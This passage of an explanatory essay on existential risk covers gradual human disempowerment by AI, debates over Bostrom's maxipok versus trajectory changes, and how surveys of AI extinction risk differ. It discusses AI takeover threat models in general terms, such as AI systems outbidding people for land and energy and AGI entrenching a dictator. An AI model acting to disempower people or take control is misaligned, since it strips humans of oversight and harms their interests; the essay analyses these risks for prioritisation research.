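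An obvious remedy is to share the wealth through payments to the public. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a similar path, in which people lose their jobs and can no longer afford to survive. It recommends managing AI's integration into society and making sure people's needs are met. Kulveit and colleagues warn that such payments could create a new problem, because a government has more power over people who depend on it than over people whose taxes it needs. They also propose limits on AI's autonomy and ownership of assets, but expect these to work mostly as stopgaps, since countries that adopted them might fall behind. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to stop the process.

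Gradual disempowerment could end in several of Bostrom's 2013 classes. In *relative disempowerment*, as Kulveit and colleagues call it, people stay comfortable and may get richer, but lose control over what the economy is for. If AI systems reached technological maturity and used nearly everything for calculations that benefit no one, the result would be a flawed realisation. If a government used AI to make itself impossible to remove and then stopped technological progress, the result would be permanent stagnation.

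In *absolute disempowerment*, people struggle to meet even their basic needs, perhaps because AI systems outbid them for land and energy. If everyone died and the machines later broke down before reaching maturity, the outcome would be human extinction. If the machines did reach maturity, the outcome could be another flawed realisation, because Bostrom's "humanity" can include machines that replace their makers. Kulveit and colleagues compare their idea to his 2002 whimpers, but whimpers happen only to posthuman civilisations, and this process could begin much sooner.

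The main objection is that a gradual problem gives people time to respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, argues that an AI takeover or an AI-assisted coup might be too late to stop by the time it became apparent, but that people would understand gradual disempowerment much better once it had begun and could use powerful AI to deal with it. The post also disputes that handing decisions to AI is necessarily bad, since humans are often selfish and incompetent, and properly aligned AI might give them more effective control over their situation. The post's guess is that such risks are ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

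Kulveit and colleagues anticipated much of this. They argue that people might notice the problem and still be unable to stop it, because losing influence in one area weakens them in the others. For example, people who tried to protect their wages through politics would face companies using their growing wealth to influence politicians and public opinion. Aligned AI would not necessarily help, since a system could perfectly follow the instructions of a company under pressure to replace its staff.

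The harder case is a world in which everyone has a loyal AI to represent them. In the LessWrong discussion of *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, one commenter could not tell whether Kulveit and colleagues thought this would never happen or that people would lose power even if it did. The paper lists AI delegates as a possible remedy, so they presumably expect delegates to help somewhat. If delegates would be enough, the main task is to make sure everyone gets one.

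Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for considering only the feedback that makes matters worse. People also form unions, protest and pass laws, in ways that vary by country, so Jedlička doubts that the whole world would move in the same direction without resistance. He cites, among others, the Luddites, English textile workers who smashed machinery in 1811 and 1812. He concedes that the direct effects of such revolts were often short-lived, so they are evidence that people resist but not that resistance succeeds. Strikes work only while employers need workers, which Kulveit and colleagues expect to change. Resistance would therefore have its best chance early on, before most people had felt much harm.

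Even if gradual disempowerment is unlikely to ruin the future on its own, it could make a sudden disaster more likely. One participant in the LessWrong discussion of *Gradual Disempowerment* gives this as a major reason to study the problem, and admits that the paper contains little about the connection. A single future could then involve both a gradual loss of influence and a decisive takeover.

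### Why the end state still matters

Sorting disasters by how they happen helps people decide where to act, but it doesn't help them judge which disaster would be worse. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues avoid that question by considering only extinction, not other existential risks. Their formula gives a shelter that halves *e* the same value whatever kind of society the survivors build, though Althaus and Gloor suspected that the survivors might build a worse one.

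The omission matters most when a measure makes one bad outcome less likely and another more likely, which is also where maxipok can go wrong. Liu and colleagues point out that AI surveillance could help catch people engineering a pandemic, but could also help a totalitarian regime find and crush its opponents. Whether the surveillance is worth having depends partly on how bad permanent tyranny would be compared with extinction, and we can't work that out from how viruses spread or how dictators gain power.

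## Replacing the category with a scale

A government deciding whether to use such surveillance has to weigh a lower risk of extinction against a worse future if people survive. Classifying the outcomes does not help much if the surveillance would leave everyone permanently less free without making life dismal. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), William MacAskill and Guive Assadi argue that people who care about the long-term future should ask how much each action changes its expected value, not only whether an outcome is an existential catastrophe. They reason that a small permanent improvement can be worth as much as a small reduction in the risk of losing everything.

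### Trajectory changes

The philosopher Nick Beckstead made an earlier version of this argument in 2013. He used "trajectory" for a rough summary of how the world develops, which he pictured as a set of graphs of wealth, technology, happiness and other things over time. A trajectory change alters where the world ends up. Curing a child's blindness helps the child and may also speed up the country's development very slightly, but the world may still end up in the same place. Similarly, if Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would soon have done so. The US Constitution is a better candidate for a trajectory change, because it could easily have been a different document and is now hard to amend.

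Beckstead agreed with Bostrom that what matters most is how present actions affect the far future. He denied that this makes reducing existential risk the best thing to do. Preventing extinction would do far more good than making the future one millionth better, but it might also be far more difficult. He counted preventing an existential catastrophe as an extreme kind of trajectory change. Later writers tend to use the term more narrowly. *Past and Future Trajectory Changes*, for example, limits it to improvements that do not come from preventing such a catastrophe. The narrower meaning makes it easier to compare the two kinds of work.

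Nobody can predict most trajectory changes in detail, which Beckstead saw as a reason to favour broad efforts such as improving education, science and political institutions. MacAskill and Assadi have more specific targets. They think the coming century may bring several moments of lock-in, when certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent. Examples include the founding of a world government, decisions about the legal rights of digital minds, and the division of resources in space.

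### Existential impact and trajectory impact

To compare the two kinds of benefit, MacAskill and Assadi measure any action *x* against a baseline action *b*, in which people waste the time or money they could have spent on *x*. They use four quantities:

- *Pb* is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe under the baseline.
- *Px* is the probability of avoiding it if people take action *x*.
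- *Kb* is the expected value of the future under the baseline, given that no existential catastrophe occurs.
- *Kx* is the expected value of the future under action *x*, again given that no existential catastrophe occurs.

The overall impact of the action is then

(*Px* − *Pb*)*Kb* + *Px*(*Kx* − *Kb*).

The part before the plus sign is the action's *existential impact*, the gain from making a catastrophe less likely. The rest is its *trajectory impact*, the gain from making the future better if no catastrophe happens.

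Their main example is a world in which small terrorist groups could use advanced biological weapons to kill everyone. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also permanently reduce cultural and moral diversity and increase authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at every point in time.

| | No world government | World government |
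|---|---|---|
| Probability of avoiding catastrophe | 0.99 | 1 |
| Value of the future if avoided | 1 | 0.95 |
| Expected value | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 1 = +0.01, and its trajectory impact is 1 × (0.95 − 1) = −0.05. The total is −0.04, so the world is better off without it. Under maxipok, the government is still the right choice, because it makes an OK outcome certain and a 5% loss is far too small to be an existential catastrophe.

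The two choices would have the same expected value, 0.99, if the government made the future 1% less valuable. This threshold rises with the size of the risk. If the terrorists had a 20% chance of killing everyone, and the government could remove that risk completely, the government would be worth having as long as it reduced the future's value by less than 20%.

The result also assumes that the danger passes after one century, although the weapons would presumably still exist. If the risk stayed at 1% per century without a world government, humanity would have about a 94% chance of surviving six centuries. That is worse than keeping 95% of the value for certain, if most of the value lies further in the future. The example shows that maxipok can lead to the wrong choice, but not that an actual world government with these effects would be a mistake.

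The division between the two impacts is partly a convention. Suppose an action raises the probability of avoiding catastrophe from 0.5 to 1 and doubles the value of the future from 1 to 2. Expected value rises by 1.5, of which the formula counts 0.5 as existential impact and 1 as trajectory impact. Valuing the extra chance of survival at the improved level would be equally reasonable and would reverse the two figures. The total would stay the same, so the choice matters only for comparing the two kinds of impact.

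A more serious limitation is that the formula treats all catastrophes as worth zero. In the earlier example of a hyper-existential catastrophe, policy B halved the chance of hell but made an OK outcome one percentage point less likely. Switching from A to B raises expected value by 0.49, but the formula gives −0.01, repeating maxipok's mistake. The formula needs a third term for changes in how bad the catastrophes are.

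### Dichotomy

Maxipok would be justified if people could do little to change the value of an OK future. MacAskill and Assadi think its best defence is *Dichotomy*, their name for the claim that, whatever people do, the future will almost certainly have either little or no value or some very high value. If values in between are so unlikely, people can substantially improve the future only by making a very valuable one more likely.

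Bostrom made a similar point in his reply to Beckstead, writing that the concept of existential risk works best when the likely futures divide sharply into very good and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures varied continuously between the two, people would need a more complicated calculation. He also acknowledged that some things, such as global values and coordination, might vary continuously and affect the long-term outcome to a corresponding degree.

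Dichotomy alone does not quite justify maxipok. Suppose every bad future is worth between 0 and 0.01 and every good one between 0.99 and 1. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points would add about 0.1, while improving a good future could add at most 0.01. But lowering the risk by one hundredth of a percentage point would add about 0.0001, while raising the value of a good future from 0.990 to 0.991 could add almost ten times as much. MacAskill and Assadi therefore add two assumptions, which they do not dispute: people can meaningfully change the probability of catastrophe, and differences in value within each group of futures are very small. Anyone who relies on Bostrom's reductions of one millionth of a percentage point would need those differences to be minute.

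### Would good societies converge?

A defender of Dichotomy could argue that any reasonably good civilisation will eventually become an excellent one. Bostrom mentioned the idea that many sufficiently good civilisations would gradually approach "the optimal track". MacAskill and Assadi compare this to gravity. An object that comes close enough to a planet is pulled into orbit or down to the surface, and a society that achieves perhaps 1% of the possible value might likewise be drawn towards 90% or more.

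They reply with the example of an immortal dictator who controls the world. The dictator might learn what is morally best and not care. If learning it would make the dictator want to act on it, the dictator could avoid hearing the arguments to keep the same goals. Societies without a dictator could also misunderstand what is good, put their own interests first, or be unable to act on better values because of earlier decisions.

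One economic argument for convergence starts from the idea that people benefit less and less from spending more on themselves. Suppose someone's satisfaction from spending *s* on personal goods is the natural logarithm of *s*, while each unit spent on moral causes always adds 0.001. This person would stop increasing personal spending at 1,000 units, because spending the next unit on a moral cause would add more satisfaction. If they had a million units, they would spend 99.9% of it on moral causes. If future people are immensely rich, even a weak desire to do good might determine how they use nearly all their wealth.

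MacAskill and Assadi point out that some selfish desires can never be fully satisfied either. A person might want to live as long as possible, or to collect galaxies as a hobby. Competition can have the same effect. One person who wants to be the richest in the world will be satisfied after overtaking everyone else, but a thousand such people could compete for ever. People's moral desires might also be mistaken, and they could use their fortunes to build endless temples to their god.

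A reader on the EA Forum suggested that moral desires might still converge. If people want to do whatever is right and share their evidence about it, their beliefs should move closer together. This would not work for people with fixed moral aims, since even unlimited evidence might not settle a dispute between someone who wants to help chickens and someone who wants to help cows. The argument gives a reason to expect some convergence among conscientious people, but the dictator's desires would not have to converge with theirs.

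### Could value have an upper limit?

Dichotomy might also hold if there is a limit to how good the world can be and most surviving civilisations would come close to it. MacAskill and Assadi describe a "common-sense utopia" in which 100 billion people at a time live happily and freely, wars have ended, nature has recovered, and animals suffer very little. Few people would give this up for a gamble with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of a larger civilisation with far more happiness. This suggests that the utopia already has a significant share of all possible value.

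One way to express the idea is to add up everyone's well-being and put the total through a function that always rises but levels off below some maximum. Extra happiness then improves the world by less and less. This fits common intuitions about utopia and prevents tiny chances of enormous benefits from dominating every decision.

The limit supports maxipok only if it falls within a narrow range. If it is too high, most surviving civilisations will not come near it. If it is too low, the world may already be near it, and a long future would add little. The view also makes the best action today depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, or on how many aliens there are, because their well-being counts towards the total. With enough aliens, anything humans do would change the total so little that the curve would be almost straight across the outcomes humans could affect, and the limit would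 have little effect on how people should compare possible benefits.

MacAskill and Assadi think the greatest difficulty comes from suffering. They imagine a hell that uses all the resources of the solar system. Suppose that, before it begins, someone could activate a technology that would either end civilisation painlessly or make the hell ten times as large. If a hell ten times as large is ten times as bad, the gamble is worth taking only if the chance of the larger hell is below 10%. (The paper says the chance of a painless end should be below 10%, apparently a slip.) They find it fairly plausible that badness grows in proportion to size, and conclude that badness has no limit even if goodness does.

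If so, bad futures would vary enormously instead of clustering near zero. About 10²² star systems are within reach. If a utopia in just one of them is nearly as good as a future can be, a universe devoted to suffering could be more than 10²² times as bad as the best possible future is good. Even a 1 in 10²² chance of such a universe would then make humanity's survival bad on balance, so promoting extinction might be one of the best things anyone could do.

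This is a strong objection to limiting only goodness. However, many people find a limit attractive because they do not want tiny probabilities to dominate their decisions, and a 1 in 10²² chance of hell is one of these. They might prefer to limit badness too, despite the strange implication that a sufficiently terrible world can hardly get any worse.

### Are the best uses of resources vastly better?

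The remaining defence is that, even if value has no limit, the best way of using resources is vastly better than the alternatives. MacAskill and Assadi use "valorium" for whatever produces the most value from a given amount of resources. For a hedonist, it might be the computer hardware that generates the most pleasure per joule. If valorium is more than a thousand times as good as the other things people are likely to produce, a civilisation that does not make it achieves almost nothing by comparison.

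We can't infer what future people are likely to do from the fact that almost every possible arrangement of matter is worthless. Almost every arrangement of matter also fails to be a working car, yet General Motors regularly makes working cars.

Evidence is mixed on whether the best human experiences are far better than the rest. Bertrand Russell wrote that he would often have sacrificed the rest of his life for a few hours of the ecstasy of love. In a survey that MacAskill and Assadi cite, more than half the respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. But people perceive light, sound and weight roughly on a logarithmic scale, so doubling a stimulus always adds about the same amount of sensation. If pleasure works the same way, the best experiences may not be so much better than the rest. Both patterns could be true, because holding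 a newborn might be many times better than eating ice cream, even if holding twins is less than twice as good as holding one baby.

MacAskill and Assadi also ask readers to choose between ten years as good as the best moments of their lives and a 0.1% chance of ten years of the best experience possible. If they lose the gamble, they get ten years no better than being unconscious. Someone who judges by expected value should gamble if they think the best possible experience is more than a thousand times as good as their own best moments. Most people probably would not gamble, but that may be because they cannot imagine such experiences. Humans did not evolve to be as happy as possible, so other minds might be capable of much greater joy, but MacAskill and Assadi leave the question open.

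### Dividing the universe

Even if valorium is far better than everything else, people who want to make it may have to share the universe with people who do not. If those who want it control 30% of the resources and everyone else produces almost nothing of value, the future will be worth about 30% of the maximum. Any other share is possible too, so there is no reason to expect only the extremes. MacAskill and Assadi consider this one of the two most general objections to Dichotomy. People could also try to change the share, since a group that gains a slightly larger one before space settlement begins might keep it permanently.

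A forum reader objected that dividing the universe among very many groups could make futures more alike. Suppose each of 10,000 groups controls an equal share and independently has a 30% chance of making valorium. Usually, between 29% and 31% of the groups will make it. Nearly all surviving civilisations would then have about the same value, and the main task would be to avoid extinction before the division.

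That conclusion follows only if nobody can change the 30%. If better education or wider moral debate before the groups separated raised each group's chance to 33%, the expected value of the future would rise by a tenth. The objection is stronger the more the groups' choices depend on many unrelated local events rather than on institutions and ideas they all inherit.

The other general objection to Dichotomy is uncertainty. Nobody knows whether societies converge, whether value has a limit, or how good valorium would be. Someone who thinks Dichotomy is probably true should still allow that it may be false. Suppose there is an 80% chance that nothing can change the value of an OK future, and a 20% chance that some project would improve it by 10%. The project then improves an OK future by 2% on average. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is already close to 100%, this is about twice as good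 as reducing existential risk by one percentage point.

MacAskill and Assadi recognise that this reasoning is too quick if much more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. If valorium is a thousand times as good as ordinary uses of resources, the possibility of producing it could outweigh every other consideration, even for someone who doubts that anything so good exists. But by the same reasoning, the possibility that it is a hundred thousand or ten billion times as good would matter even more. Unless people's confidence falls as fast as the stakes rise, the most extreme theory always outweighs the others and the expected value has no finite limit. They take this as a reason to distrust that way of comparing moral theories.

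### Does anything except extinction last?

Maxipok might still be right if the effects of everything except an existential catastrophe eventually fade. Dictatorships fall, religions change, and hardly anyone can say how a Bronze Age dispute affects life now. MacAskill and Assadi reply that the correct rule would then be to maximise the chance that civilisation survives in some form, which is narrower than maxipok. That rule would give people little reason to prevent an AI takeover, because the AI systems could continue civilisation without humans.

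They also think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction, partly because of artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities. People could instruct it to enforce a constitution. Unlike a human government, it could make exact copies of itself, store them in many places, and restore an earlier version if its goals began to change. A dictator who held power for only ten years might use the time to secure another twenty, develop AGI, and then rule indefinitely.

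The other reason is distance. An attacker would struggle to hit targets many light years away, while the defenders could surround themselves with dust clouds or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted. If defending a star system is much easier than conquering one, whoever settles a system first may keep it permanently.

The philosophical literature treats prediction as a separate problem from persistence. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney, 2022) examines the objection that far-future effects may be so hard to predict that near-term considerations should mostly decide what people do. *Why are longtermists so much less focused on human extinction these days?* (Hutchinson, 2026) raises a similar doubt about the shift towards problems such as extreme concentration of power. Hutchinson thinks the effects of most actions disappear within years or centuries, whereas extinction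 is clearly permanent. Immortal rulers might make dictatorships last longer, but new technology has often upset the balance of power in the past, and AGI would bring a great deal of it.

In the discussion below Hutchinson's post, MacAskill estimated a less than 1% chance of an event by 2100 that stops life from Earth ever spreading to the stars. He argued that an AI that replaced humanity would probably settle space itself, and that another intelligent species might evolve if a pandemic killed everyone. He estimated a more than 50% chance of an event that meaningfully affects the long-term value of civilisation, though he accepted that a *predictable* effect was less likely.

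These figures are less decisive than they seem. If a typical event in the second group changed the future's value by 1%, a 50% chance of one would mean an expected change of only 0.5%, while a 1% chance of losing everything means an expected loss of 1%. Many events in the second group would be existential catastrophes by Bostrom's definition, including a takeover by AI systems that created almost nothing of value. MacAskill's reply is therefore a good argument against concentrating on extinction, but not against maxipok, which already covers those takeovers.

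Ben Millwood, another participant, questioned whether preventing extinction is as permanent as Hutchinson supposed. If the risk stays high, preventing extinction only delays it, as Thorstad also argued. Many people expect space settlement to lower the risk, but the distances that would protect people from a shared disaster could also preserve their institutions and ideas. Someone who relies on settlement to make survival last therefore needs a special reason to think it would make only survival last.

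### A rule of thumb or a principle?

To test maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi restate it as the precise claim that, in the decisions that matter most for the long-term future, any action that is near-best overall is also close to near-best in existential impact. For example, an action that achieves 90% of the greatest possible overall impact might have to achieve at least 88% of the greatest possible existential impact. Greaves and MacAskill make a similar claim in *The Case for Strong Longtermism* (2021), that in the most important decisions every option that is near-best overall is near-best for the far future. The precise version of maxipok fails in the world-government case because the better choice does nothing to reduce existential risk.

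Owen Cotton-Barratt, whose objections appear in the EA Forum's *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, thought this version was much stronger than the original. Bostrom had called maxipok a rule of thumb, which can be useful without always being right, so one failure is not enough to reject it. The proper test is how often it gives good advice compared with other rules people might realistically follow. Cotton-Barratt complained that MacAskill and Assadi had refuted a strong claim and then recommended other priorities without showing that pursuing them would usually work better.

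This is a fair criticism of how much the world-government example proves. But MacAskill and Assadi did not invent the stronger view, since Bostrom had written in an earlier paper, *Astronomical Waste*, that for certain utilitarians, minimising existential risk should be priority "number one, two, three and four". People who direct money or careers by this rule need to know how often it fails, and MacAskill and Assadi identify conditions in which it probably would.

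Cotton-Barratt also suggested a weaker form of Dichotomy, in which most lock-ins with predictable, harmful long-term effects would leave the world less than 10% as good as it would have been without them. Such lock-ins would themselves be existential catastrophes, so preventing them would already be part of following maxipok. If the world government destroyed 95% of the future's value instead of 5%, for instance, founding it would make an existential catastrophe certain and so would violate maxipok. He accepted that there could be exceptions, such as a universe split equally between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that does not.

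Neither side has much evidence on whether most harmful lock-ins are that severe. Part of the disagreement, though, is about which baseline to measure from. In Forethought's 2025 essay series *Better Futures*, MacAskill divides the value of the future into "Surviving", the chance of avoiding a near-total loss of value this century, and "Flourishing", the expected value of the future if we avoid that loss. He thinks the chance of surviving is above 80%, but that a surviving civilisation will probably achieve less than 10% of the value of the best feasible futures.

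Suppose we have an 80% chance of surviving, and the future if we survive would have 10% of the greatest possible value. The expected loss from failing to flourish is then 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 of the greatest possible value. The expected loss from failing to survive is 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, because the lost future would have had only 10% of that value. Failure to flourish is therefore 36 times as large a problem, as MacAskill points out in Forethought's *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*. This compares the size of the problems, not how much anyone can do about them. A million dollars would do more good spent on the smaller problem if it would solve one hundredth of that problem but only one ten-thousandth of the larger.

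A civilisation permanently stuck at 10% of the best feasible value could easily be a flawed realisation in Bostrom's sense, since it would achieve only a small part of what was possible. Helping civilisation to flourish would then count as reducing existential risk. Under Greaves's definition, the same outcome might not count as a catastrophe, because it would be no worse than what people could already expect. MacAskill's pessimism about flourishing therefore weakens the case for maxipok only if "existential catastrophe" excludes the mediocre futures he expects.

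### Grand challenges

Instead of maxipok, MacAskill and Assadi recommend working on "grand challenges", which they define as events whose surrounding decisions change the expected value of life originating on Earth by at least 0.1%. The world government would qualify, because it changes expected value by about 4%. Many existential risks would also qualify, and MacAskill and Assadi still consider them important. The threshold creates another category, but a broad one that includes improvements as well as harms far less severe than a catastrophe.

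Some of their proposals would delay lock-in. Governments could temporarily ban space settlement, or write treaties on digital rights that expire unless countries renew them. Other proposals would improve whatever becomes permanent, by preventing any single country or company from controlling AGI or by encouraging people to reflect on their values before making irreversible decisions.

*Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* objects that an event can have permanent effects without anyone knowing whether they will be good. A space treaty signed now might prevent a much better one later. Making people immortal would shape the future, but it could entrench bad rulers or give everyone time to become wiser. Preventing extinction also has uncertain effects, since the survivors might create a terrible world, but it is clear what success would look like.

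Even that advantage is smaller in practice. A reader of Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary of the paper, pointed out that people disagree about how to reduce existential risk. Some want to stop AI development, while others want responsible developers to move quickly so that reckless ones do not develop advanced AI first. Maxipok cannot settle that dispute, and considering trajectory impact as well gives people more to disagree about.

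Bostrom had warned Beckstead that one can keep making a principle safer by weakening it, until it amounts to "do what is best" and gives no guidance. Grand challenges are more definite, but identifying them requires estimating changes of a tenth of a percent in the value of the entire future. *Beyond Maxipok*, an earlier post by Cotton-Barratt, suggests a simpler goal to pursue alongside maxipok, which is to put the world in a position to start a good process of reflection. People do not yet know what such a process requires, so the post advises against committing to any particular version.

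Maxipok may also make cooperation easier. A commenter on the paper's forum summary thought the United States, China and Russia might agree not to do anything that would end the world, but would find it much harder to agree on which values or decision-making procedures to make permanent. Before a forum debate on the subject, Tremlett (2025), in *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, offered participants the sample question of whether any way of increasing the future's value has moral support as wide as reducing the risk of extinction. Delaying irreversible decisions is perhaps the best candidate. Rivals who want different futures may all prefer a delay to losing now, though a country that expected to win would have little reason to wait.

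## What surveys and forecasts count as existential risk

MacAskill and Assadi's formula requires the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe. Most published figures that seem to give this probability measure something else. In 2013 Bostrom wrote that people who had examined the matter typically put total existential risk this century at 10–20%. He supported this in a note with two figures, both about extinction.

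### Where the 10–20% came from

The first figure came from an informal poll at a conference in Oxford in July 2008. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, reported a median estimate of 19% for human extinction before 2100. They did not say how many people had answered, and they advised readers to treat the results with caution, partly because they had left out blank answers, some of which might have meant zero.

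The poll also asked about smaller disasters, and the medians show how much depends on the threshold:

| Cause | At least 1 million dead | At least 1 billion dead | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligent AI | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Largest engineered pandemic | 30% | 10% | 2% |
| All nuclear wars | 30% | 10% | 1% |
| Largest natural pandemic | 60% | 5% | 0.05% |

Respondents considered a natural pandemic six times as likely as an AI disaster to kill at least a million people, but they considered AI a hundred times as likely as a natural pandemic to cause extinction. Several respondents suggested adding a totalitarian world government to the list of risks. Such a government could cause permanent stagnation, which the survey's 19% estimate excludes because it covers only extinction.

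Bostrom's other figure came from the Stern Review, which assumed a 0.1% chance of extinction each year, or about 9.5% over a century (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰). The review used this rate in its economic model to give slightly less weight to future benefits, since there might be nobody left to enjoy them. The rate was an assumption, not a forecast, but the forum post *Current Estimates for Likelihood of X-Risk?* treated it as one, using it with the 2008 poll to estimate existential risk at about 10%.

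If extinction alone had a probability of 10–19%, total existential risk would be higher, unless the other three of Bostrom's 2013 classes had negligible probability.

Ord's estimate of about one in six for the next century covers all existential catastrophes, including collapse and dystopia. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that it is similar to the result of the 2008 poll, which was 19% for extinction alone. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) reports a lower figure from a more recent forecasting exercise, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose 80 experts gave a median 6% chance of extinction this century. Because these estimates come from different people, subtracting either extinction figure from Ord's total gives little information about the probability of other existential catastrophes. The result is −2.3%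 with the poll's figure and 10.7% with the tournament's.

Ord said he meant his numbers to show the right order of magnitude. Only natural dangers have a long record to work from. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites a study that used the survival of the genus *Homo* to put the risk of extinction from natural causes below 1 in 870,000 a year, or roughly 1 in 8,700 a century. Ord's total is more than a thousand times higher, so nearly all of it reflects his judgement about dangers that people create. He put the risk from engineered pandemics at 1 in 30, while two other researchers called the chance that they would cause full extinction "extremely low". The gap may reflect both a real disagreement and Ord's broader definition.

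### A 10% chance of what?

Estimates of the danger from AI are often 10%. Ord gave this as the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI that does not share human goals, although ÓhÉigeartaigh describes it as an estimate of extinction. The research group AI Impacts also found a median of 10% in its latest survey of AI researchers, which it conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

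In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction at more than 10%. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) gives the period as "within the next decade" (by 2036) in the article and "this decade" (by about 2030) in the summary above it.

Two other recent studies set lower thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025. The experts judged that, under business as usual, 18 of 24 types of AI risk each had a more than 10% chance of causing a catastrophic outcome within five years. "Catastrophic" meant something like a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which COVID-19 easily exceeded.

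The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a May and June 2026 survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with unusually good forecasting records). In the survey, a global catastrophe meant that more than 10% of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died by the end of it, which would now be more than 820 million people.

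| Source | Outcome | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Existential catastrophe from AI | A century | 10% |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, from AI | No limit | Median 10% |
| Hubinger | Human extinction from AI | A decade | More than 10% |
| *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* | Over 1 million deaths or $100 billion in losses, for example | Five years | More than 10% for each of 18 risks |
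| Forecasting Research Institute | AI-related catastrophe killing over 10% of people | To 2100, if AI progress is rapid | Median 10% |

The time limit alone can greatly change what a figure means. If the risk were constant, a 10% chance per decade would compound to about 65% over a century, while a 10% chance per century would be about 1% per decade. The risk from AI is probably not constant, so neither conversion is reliable.

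The experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI progressed rapidly and 2% if it progressed slowly. They thought smaller disasters were far more likely. Their median forecast was 62% for an AI-driven event by 2050 that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage, compared with 5% under rapid progress and 1% under slow progress for a catastrophe that killed a tenth of humanity by the same date.

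*Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) collects individual estimates that are just as hard to compare. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown, so averaging the two estimates would not give a meaningful probability.

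Any threshold based on deaths would also miss a permanent world dictatorship that took power without bloodshed.

### How AI Impacts worded its questions

AI Impacts has asked researchers about the worst outcomes in several ways. In one question, respondents assume that machines will eventually outperform humans at every task, then divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The median probability for the worst outcome was 5% in 2022. In another question, respondents estimate the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

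These questions cover different futures. If AI systems permanently made every important decision but looked after people extremely well, a respondent might count this as disempowerment in one question and as an extremely good outcome in the other. Permanent rule by a human dictator using AI would surely be an extremely bad outcome, but it is less clear that the *species* would be disempowered. Someone who doubts that such capable machines will ever exist can also give a high answer to the conditional question and a low one to the other.

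In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report the results of an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. ÓhÉigeartaigh notes that the share who gave at least a 10% chance to extinction or something equally bad ranged from 37.8% to 51.4%, depending on how the question was framed. Later writers have tended to drop these details. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes an average of 14.4% from the survey as "extinction risk" within 100 years, although the question also covered disempowerment. The review also warns that people use "doom" to mean different things.

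Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, covers the 2024 round. AI Impacts invited 19,874 researchers who had published at leading AI venues, received 2,052 responses, and analysed 1,580. The median answer to the general question about extinction or disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% in 2023, and the mean was 18.3%.

The doubling is less dramatic than it sounds, because people tend to answer in round numbers. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the question, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If 2% of respondents had said 5% instead of 10%, the median would have fallen below 10%. The sample also probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less than they used to. The answers were more than 18 months old when the results appeared.

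Language models' estimates vary much less than researchers' do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) put the general question to 241 models from 33 developers. The median estimate was 10%, and the middle 90% of estimates fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, whereas researchers' answers had ranged from 0% to 100%. The models' agreement is weak support for the 10% figure, since they were presumably trained on many of the same articles that quote it.

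### What the public says

The public can seem very worried about extinction or only moderately worried, depending on the question. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 poll of 1,770 American adults in which 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. Coleman and colleagues instead asked for a percentage and defined extinction as an outcome in which "no human being will ever live anymore". The median estimate for extinction from any cause in the next 100 years was 5% in each of two American samples (185 people in 2022 and 251 in 2024). In a Chinese sample of 143 people, the median for this century was 15%, but the difference from the first American sample was not statistically significant.

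A third American group gave a median of 12%. Their question mentioned nuclear war, asteroids, AI and engineered pandemics as examples, while the question in the 2024 survey did not. Naming possible causes may make a disaster seem more likely, an effect called unpacking bias that Sandberg and Bostrom warned about in 2008. Coleman and colleagues did not test for this directly but recommend doing so.

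Answers about priorities depend just as much on how the question is asked. When Coleman and colleagues asked about extinction on its own, 62.7% of Americans agreed that reducing the risk should be society's "very highest priority". When another sample ranked it against seven other issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. The researchers also asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve first place. The median answer was 20%, but it fell to 9.5% among people who had first considered the same question for a city of one million. The lower threshold made no significant difference to how they divided resources between extinction and other problems.

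### Testing Parfit's comparison

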